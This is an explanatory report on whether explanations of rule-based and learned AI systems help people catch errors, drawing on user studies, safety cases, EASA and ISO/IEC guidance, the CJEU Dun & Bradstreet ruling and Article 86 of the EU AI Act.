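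The rules depend on the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. The researchers taught this idea to everyone. The learned rules for winning are roughly these:

- In one move: complete a line.
- In two moves: make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- In three moves: make a move that gives you one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and that leaves you able to play the two-move win afterwards.

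The main comparison had 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. Half practised on example positions and learned which move was right. The other half also saw explanations that the researchers had drawn from the learned rules. The explanations made no difference to one-move wins. For two-move wins, people who saw the explanations did better than those who did not (p = 0.028, meaning a difference this large would turn up less than 3% of the time if the explanations had no effect). For three-move wins, their scores fell after they studied the explanations (p = 0.005).

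The harm is better supported than the benefit. Because the researchers tested three kinds of position, a standard correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The result for three-move wins meets that threshold, but the result for two-move wins does not. A second experiment, with students, was too small to settle the matter because only four of them practised without explanations.

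Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window. The first condition for a helpful explanation is that people can learn it. They treat a learner as someone searching through possible sets of rules, and estimate the number of sets with n if-then statements as

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n),

where m is the number of rule templates, p the number of basic ideas, and j the largest number of conditions in a template. In the island game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, which comes to 32ⁿ. With two statements there are 1,024 possibilities, with four about a million, and with seven, the length of the three-move rule, about 34 billion.

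The second condition is that applying the rule takes less mental work than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule fails this condition because anyone would look for a winning move anyway.

The researchers estimated how many statements people could handle from participants' written descriptions of their strategies. The online participants rarely described more than two statements of the three-move rule, and the students rarely more than four. These limits come from the same experiments that the window is meant to explain, so the idea needs testing on new people and other rules. Still, the result gives reason for caution about explanations that look several steps ahead. For example, the trees for safety shields can show an operator that even braking would end in a collision two steps later, but seeing this may not help her judge the next case better.

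### Clear models and missed mistakes

For safety, it matters more whether an explanation helps people notice that the system is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw how the model worked, while others saw only its output. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers made both versions give the same predictions for almost every apartment. Any difference in participants' behaviour therefore came from how the model was presented.

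The clear two-fact version showed people that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. They predicted its output better than people who saw any other version. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a closed box. On average, people would have done better to accept the model's price than to adjust it.

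The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was far too high because it added value for each bathroom without accounting for how few people could live there. In the first experiment, people who could see the price per bathroom corrected the model less than people who could not see how it worked, although that information might have helped them catch the error. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to those of a typical American home, gave the same result.

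In the third experiment the difference disappeared. This time people estimated the prices of all the apartments before they saw the model. To measure how far they then moved, the researchers used a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-fact model and the closed eight-fact one.

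Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details of a clear model had distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with the clear model again corrected the model less, but there was no significant difference among participants who saw the message. The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own judgement first, and hiding the model's details until users ask for them.

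The first and last of these could work in the yard. An operator reading "rule 1: no, rule 2: no, rule 3: no, so go" is not looking at the camera picture, which may show a person. A warning that the camera and the range finder disagree would direct her to the problem. Asking for her own judgement first is harder with a moving vehicle, because it takes time she could use to brake.

The experiments used a weighted sum, not rules, and the researchers say that rule lists and expert users might give different results. Readers have to do arithmetic to follow a weighted sum, but with a short rule list they can stop at the first rule that applies. Even so, the finding counts against the assumption that showing people how a model works can only help them.

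### Advice that is wrong a third of the time

Van der Waa and colleagues tested reliance more directly in a second experiment, with 45 new participants. This time the insulin system gave correct advice in only two-thirds of cases, because some of its thresholds were wrong. For instance, the correct dose was higher above 26 degrees, but the system advised a higher dose only above 31. Participants practised on 18 cases and learned after each one which dose had been correct. They then made 30 decisions with the advice, and with an explanation if their group received one.

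Participants who saw rules or past cases followed the system's advice more often than those who saw neither, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. This was so even though the rules displayed the system's thresholds, from which an attentive participant could in principle have worked out when to overrule it.

The result for rules is fragile (p = 0.049), and van der Waa and colleagues reached it after excluding one person who had followed the advice only a third of the time. The effect of past cases was much clearer. The researchers counted how often people followed the advice without separating right advice from wrong. As the two imaginary operators showed, people with equal scores can accept different numbers of errors, so the experiment does not show how many of the extra agreements were mistakes.

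More detailed explanations can lead people to rely too much on a system. Lage and colleagues cite work by Bussone and others on decision support for clinicians, in which very detailed explanations raised trust but also led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but lowered trust. A designer who measured only trust would choose the detailed explanations and miss the over-reliance.

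### Are shorter rules more convincing?

Learning algorithms penalise long rules, and many researchers assume that people prefer short ones. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) distinguish three qualities that this assumption conflates. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they already know, and more plausible if they find it more convincing as an explanation.

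A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is easy to understand, but it conflicts with what people know about weather. A model that always gives the most common output is even easier to apply, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgements of learned rules on four topics from 390 people. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and on two of the topics people preferred longer ones. The researchers connect these results to known errors of judgement, such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed description as more probable than a general one that includes it. Another is that people pay too little attention to how many cases support a claim.

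This doesn't contradict the finding that longer rules take longer to use, because a person can find a rule convincing and still be slow to apply it. But it is a problem for anyone who judges explanations by how convincing they are, because adding a condition could make a rule more persuasive while making it worse. Suppose the engineers show drivers two versions of a rule, "if fast and wet, slow" and "if fast, wet and wipers on, slow". Drivers may think the second is better informed, although it would not slow the vehicle on wet ground with the wipers off.

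People's ratings of their own understanding have a similar weakness. In van der Waa and colleagues' first experiment, people who had seen rules rated their understanding higher than people who had seen no explanation. Yet across all participants, this rating had practically no correlation (−0.007) with the share of correct predictions. It also did not correlate significantly with whether people named the decisive factor. In the first apartment experiment, people expressed more confidence in the clear two-fact model than in the closed eight-fact one, but they followed both equally closely.

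Lage and colleagues found that satisfaction matched performance, in that people disliked the explanations that slowed them down. But they point out that online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so the ratings may partly reflect pay. Satisfaction ratings can't replace a count of correct answers, but they are still worth collecting because an operator who hates a display may switch it off.

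### Testing the operators

The people in these experiments were mostly online workers, students and other members of the public. They had only a short introduction or practice session with the system, their mistakes could not hurt anyone, and they could usually take as long as they liked. An experienced operator might do better, because she knows the yard and has seen the vehicle make mistakes, or worse, because she works under time pressure and has watched it get thousands of decisions right. The results give the yard engineers good reasons to distrust their intuitions, but not enough evidence to choose which display to install.

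One response is to judge explanations only by whether they are faithful, without testing them on users. Jacovi and Goldberg are wary of user tests because people can do better with an explanation that has nothing to do with how the system works. Many researchers skip these tests anyway. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a review of 62 articles on explanation. Nearly all of the articles stressed that explanations serve a user's need, but 41% did not test theirs on users.

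Explanations are meant to help people act. An explanation that lists hundreds of words may be accurate but useless to an operator who has three seconds to act on it. Engineers should therefore test both whether the explanation matches the program and whether operators act better with it. They should check the match first, because otherwise a successful user test may only show that a false explanation is helpful.

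For the yard, the engineers could run the test in a simulator with the operators who will do the job. One group would see only the camera picture, another would also see the vehicle's output, and a third would see the output and the rule that fired. All three would have to respond within the time the real vehicle allows. The engineers would include some scenes in which the range finder is wrong, and count missed dangers separately from needless stops.

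The number of planted errors can affect how carefully people check the advice. In the insulin experiment, a third of the advice was wrong, which gave people a strong reason to stay alert. If the real vehicle is wrong once in a thousand decisions, an operator may stop checking, so a short session full of errors would make her look more careful than she will be in her third month. Long sessions with few errors would be more realistic, but the engineers would need many operators or many days, because an operator who faces only three planted errors in a day provides very little data.

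If the third group misses more dangers than the second, the engineers should take the rule off the live screen. The trace would stay in the log, where an investigator can read it when no one is in danger.

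## What regulators, standards and courts ask for

Tests with operators can help engineers decide what to show on the live screen, but they don't settle whether a company has to explain its vehicle's decisions, or to whom. One view is that a system needs no explanation if it has passed good enough tests.

### Does safety need explanations?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, because they could see that it worked. The philosopher London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that much of medicine is like this. Where people know little about causes, he thinks checking that a system's advice is accurate can matter more than explaining how the system produced it.

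London also quotes William Swartout, a computer scientist who worked on explaining medical programs. Swartout held that a justification shows why a program's actions "are reasonable in terms of principles of the domain". A full explanation of MYCIN's tetracycline rule would then have to cover both the chemistry of growing bones and the judgement that stained teeth are bad. A regulator who insisted on this for every rule would have to reject some rules that work. Companies might also invent reasons, and a story like "bacteria eating glucose" would meet the requirement.

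Engineers can also verify some properties of learned rules completely, without explaining any individual decision. Eight of the yard list's 32 possible inputs include a near obstacle, and a program can instantly confirm that the output is "stop" for all eight.

The main objection is that tests cover too few situations, and only those that somebody thought to include. To show with 95% confidence that the vehicle fails dangerously in fewer than one drive in a million, the company would need about three million independent drives without a dangerous failure. At 200 drives a day, that would take 41 years, and a change to the list could mean starting again.

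Tests can also measure the wrong thing. The asthma rule agreed with the hospital records, and people caught it because they could read it. London could fairly reply that the researchers needed a better test, such as the trial that Cooper and colleagues suggested. But some patients might have come to harm before a trial exposed the danger, a risk that reading the rule avoided.

Reading the rules takes little effort and can reveal hazards, but it can't replace testing because it can't show that no hazards are left. The same researchers missed the patterns for chest pain and lung disease. If a reviewer can't think of a good reason for a condition such as "wipers on", that condition is worth testing.

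Another argument for explanations is that they let operators step in before an accident. This argument has weaker evidence, because explanations can also lead people to accept wrong advice. Explanations are therefore easier to justify for developers, assessors and investigators, who have time to check them, than for an operator watching a moving vehicle.

### Explanations in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and place. It starts from a broad claim, such as "the vehicle is safe enough to move trailers in this yard", and divides it into narrower claims until there is evidence for each. This makes it easier to see where an explanation can help.

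| Claim about the yard vehicle | What an explanation adds | What else the engineers need |
|---|---|---|
| The list's output is "stop" whenever the readings show a near obstacle | The abductive explanation, obstacle and near, proves this for every combination of readings | Nothing more for the list itself |
| The readings show an obstacle whenever a person is in the way | Nothing, because the trace starts from the readings | Tests of the camera and the range finder |
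| "Near" leaves enough room to stop | It identifies the threshold to check | Braking tests with loaded trailers on wet ground |
| The list controls the vehicle | Replaying the log shows whether the list gives the recorded outputs | Inspection of the wiring and the installed software |
| The operator will step in when the vehicle is wrong | It may help or harm | Trials with the operators |
| Investigators can reconstruct an accident | The trace shows the steps the program took | Tests of whether the recorder survives a crash |

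The explanation alone is enough to support only the first claim, which is about the list rather than the yard. The other claims depend on hardware or people, so they need other evidence as well.

An assessor can test each explanation in the safety case by asking whether it would look different if the claim were false. If the company claims that slowing on wet ground prevents skidding, a hundred traces in which rule 3 fired don't support the claim, because they would look the same if wet ground had no effect on braking. The same traces are useful evidence that the list controls the vehicle, because a vehicle controlled by something else would probably have behaved differently in some of those cases.

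Explanations can also count against a safety case. If an explanation shows that the vehicle slows because its wipers are on, the engineers have to withdraw the claim that it slows on wet ground. An assessor should be suspicious of a safety case in which every explanation is reassuring, because the company may have left out the unfavourable ones.

### What the aviation regulator expects

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024. The paper is not law, but it sets out in some detail what EASA expects, so companies that want approval for machine learning can see early on what approval might require.

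EASA calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system, but developers must first give good reason to believe that the system does what they intended. Without that confidence, EASA considers explainability "impractical". It also accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "black box", in which case they have to deal with the remaining risk in some other way.

The guidance seems to cover a learned rule list, because an algorithm chose the rules from labelled cases. It doesn't target rule-based algorithms that EASA has already certified. The same three yard rules could therefore need different evidence depending on whether an engineer or an algorithm chose them. This difference makes sense, because an engineer can usually say which requirement each of her rules serves.

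EASA also grades components by how critical they are, and it will not initially accept machine learning at the most critical grades. As worded, this limit would apply to a readable list of three learned rules as well as to a neural network.

EASA includes the level of detail and the timing of explanations in its definition of explainability, and it groups the people who need explanations by when they need them. Developers, certifying authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators want a very detailed view of how the system works internally. Pilots and air traffic controllers need an explanation that suits the task and arrives in time to be useful.

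The amount of explanation EASA asks for also depends on the system's authority. At Level 1A, the system only helps a person perceive, for example by displaying nearby traffic more clearly, and EASA asks for no explanations beyond what its existing cockpit design rules require. Explanations become necessary from Level 1B, where the system helps a person choose. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely or not at all. The driverless yard vehicle would probably count as Level 3, which the second issue doesn't cover.

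EASA sets nine objectives for explanations to everyone other than the end user. It uses "should", not "must", because the paper isn't binding.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people who need explanations, with their roles and expertise |
| EXP-02 | State what each group needs |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 | Have the system indicate how confident it is in its output |
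| EXP-05 | Monitor whether the inputs stay within the conditions the developers specified |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether the outputs stay within the specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays at the specified level |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve it |

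EXP-05 could have protected the yard vehicle from its faulty wiper rule. EASA wants the monitor to check both the range and the distribution of the inputs. The log had almost no cases of wet ground with the wipers off, so a monitor that checked combinations of readings could have raised an alarm when the vehicle met one. A monitor that checked each reading separately would have missed it, because "wet" and "wipers off" both appear often in the log.

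EASA's EXP-03 lets the applicant choose the method, so it is less demanding than it looks. EASA's examples for image-processing networks include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the output. Rudin warned that these maps can be nearly the same for quite different outputs. EASA says its examples are illustrative and expects research to replace them.

Under EXP-09, the most concrete of the nine, the recorder should start no later than the system and run for as long as the system operates. After an accident, the data should let investigators reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and find when communication between the system and its user got worse. An aircraft needs a memory unit that survives a crash and keeps its data without power. The data is for official safety investigations, which aim to prevent accidents, not to establish who was responsible.

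If two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs, investigators can't tell from that data alone which one ran. The yard engineers should therefore also record the software version, the rule that fired and whether the separate emergency brake acted.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars, is narrower and easier to check. It requires the car to store a time-stamped entry for certain events, such as when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. An inspector can trigger these events and look for the entries. The entries help to show whether the system or the driver was in control, but they do not show which conditions led to an emergency manoeuvre.

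EASA's objectives help most with establishing what acted, through the recording under EXP-09. An applicant could use EXP-03 to report which rule fired, which conditions were sufficient for the output, or which would have changed it, but EASA doesn't require any of these in particular. Whether a rule is true of the world falls mainly under separate objectives on training data and testing.

None of the nine objectives specifies a test of whether an explanation is correct. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds a similar gap in EASA's objectives on operating conditions, for which no regulatory guidance specifies tools or methods. For explanations to end users, EASA proposes five attributes that it hopes to make measurable: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. To measure validity, engineers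 would have to compare the explanation with the program.

### Symbolic AI and the formal rules

EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarising the opening chapters, EASA distinguishes symbolic AI from an ordinary program in which people wrote every rule into the code. EASA thinks symbolic AI needs additional oversight, according to the post, because a reasoning engine draws its own conclusions from a base of knowledge.

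MYCIN would count as symbolic under that distinction, because it worked out which of its hand-written rules to combine for each patient. Its mistakes support EASA's caution, since a person could read every rule and still not foresee that one careless answer would lead MYCIN to infer that a patient was taking no steroids.

According to the same post, EASA would have an independent oversight system replace the human supervisor when a system runs unattended. Nobody would be there to read an explanation during operation, so the log would be for engineers and investigators.

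Formal rules are still some way off. EASA's plan for its rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the work on the second issue of the concept paper. EASA published a first proposal on 10 November 2025. It covers systems that learn from data at Levels 1 and 2, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Reinforcement learning and knowledge-based systems are to follow.

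According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) said only that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context, which leaves each applicant much to negotiate.

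### Two kinds of explanation in the ISO/IEC specification

The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, in September 2025. It offers guidance, a vocabulary and a survey of methods. Its readers include developers, auditors and regulators. Its examples include a judge deciding how far to rely on a bail score and a doctor considering overruling an unusual diagnosis.

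The vocabulary distinguishes two things an explanation can express. A "rationale" for a decision identifies causes that affected how the system made it. A "justification" is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it affected the system. Justification in this sense differs from what MYCIN's rules lacked, which was a reason to believe that a rule is correct about the world.

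In the yard vehicle example, a loose cable triggered rule 1 and stopped the vehicle while a pallet lay close in front of it. The sensor fault is the rationale for the stop. "There was a pallet close ahead" is a justification, because a near obstacle is sufficient for a stop. Under the ISO/IEC specification, both count as explanations, so a company could use the specification's terms correctly and still let its customer believe the pallet caused the stop. A buyer who wants to know the cause should ask specifically for the rationale.

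ISO/IEC also note that an explanation for an end user may favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings, because several paths may lead from the input to the output and the user may be able to influence only some of them. This is reasonable when every path presented is real and the user is deciding what to do next. It would be a poor principle for a mechanic or an investigator, who needs to know about the cable even if the operator could do nothing about it.

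Two of the definitions are close to being tests. "Behavioural accuracy" is how closely the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's decisions, much like the fidelity of a surrogate. Researchers measure "simulatability" by asking people to predict an output. Neither definition includes a pass mark, and an explanation with high behavioural accuracy overall could still fail to match the system's decisions in hazardous states.

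Of the five questions, a rationale can cover which rule fired and what acted, and a justification can cover which conditions were enough, but neither has to show that the rule is true of the world.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

A regulator can demand a company's logs before approving a system, but a person affected by a decision usually can't. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what such a person can demand when a company uses her personal data. The case was about credit, not safety, but a dispute over a list of rules would be much the same.

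A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to disclose more because of a trade secret.

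In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet, which had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The court held that this did not let her understand how the company had predicted her behaviour. The judgment became final, but the company gave her no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to act because it thought the company had already done enough.

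CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. He listed four things:

1. The personal data about CK that went into the score.
2. The mathematical formula.
3. The value that the company gave her for each factor.
4. The intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer. For that, the company would have to hand over a list of scores calculated with the same rule, from six months before hers to six months after. If the formula it disclosed did not reproduce those scores, she would know something was wrong.

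According to the Vienna court, the information CK received showed that her credit was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The company's explanation therefore did not seem to describe the calculation used in her case. The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute.

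The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It noted that where the English text of the law has "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that can mean "procedure" and "principles". It also reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest a decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

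The Court held that a company can't meet this duty just by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex the system is, the company has to give an explanation that lets the person understand which of her data it used. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

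The words "actually applied" matter most for someone who suspects that an explanation is false, because a company can't meet its duty by explaining a different calculation, however clearly. If Dun & Bradstreet made a separate assessment for the phone operator, CK has a right to see it. The company must also explain how it reached that result and why it differs from the score it gave her.

The Court held that a company that wants to withhold its formula as a trade secret, or to protect other people's data, must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

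The ruling would not necessarily stop a company from giving its rules as an explanation. The Court objected to formulas and complete descriptions because people can't follow them, and most people could follow the three rules of the yard list. A MYCIN trace with about 90 successful rules would clearly fail. An abductive explanation is often short and would fit the ruling well if the company also described the general principle behind it.

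Whoever shortens a trace decides what to leave out, and the reader can't tell from the short explanation whether that choice was honest. The expert's list of scores would have helped the reader check this, but the Court did not make it part of the required explanation. An authority or a court that receives the protected material could check it, though the Court doesn't say how.

The Court of Justice gave people a right to know what affected the result, which answers the last of the five questions. A company may also have to describe what would have changed the result, but the ruling treats this as one acceptable way to explain, not a fixed requirement. The ruling covers the rule that fired only to the extent that it is part of the principles applied. The company's explanation does not have to show that its rules are true of the world. CK could learn that her address lowered her score without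 learning whether people at such addresses pay their bills less often.

The ruling would probably not help the yard worker who had to jump clear of the vehicle. The right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, using personal data, with legal or similarly serious effects. The vehicle measured obstacles and distances and did not assess her as an individual.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

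The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, gives people another right to an explanation in Article 86. A person has this right when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision about her, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right CK used, this one applies even if the system did not decide alone.

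Article 86 leaves out most safety systems, although its mention of safety suggests that the right would help the yard worker. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, except for safety components of critical infrastructure, including road traffic. AI that serves as a safety component of a product is classed as high-risk through product law instead, so Article 86 doesn't cover it. The right also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same one.

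Explaining the system's role would help show whether a person or the AI system made the decision. The "main elements" might include the rule that fired or the conditions that were sufficient for the result, but the Act doesn't specify which. It doesn't require an explanation to include the conditions that would have changed the result or evidence that the rules are true, and Article 86 sets no test for whether an explanation is correct.

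It is less clear when people can use the right under Article 86, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the Act, and the amended version took effect in July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that this version postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

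Those duties are in a different chapter from Article 86, which suggests that the Article 86 right already applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and a company might argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect. Until a court settles this, someone refused a loan by a fully automated system would do better to rely on the right that CK used.
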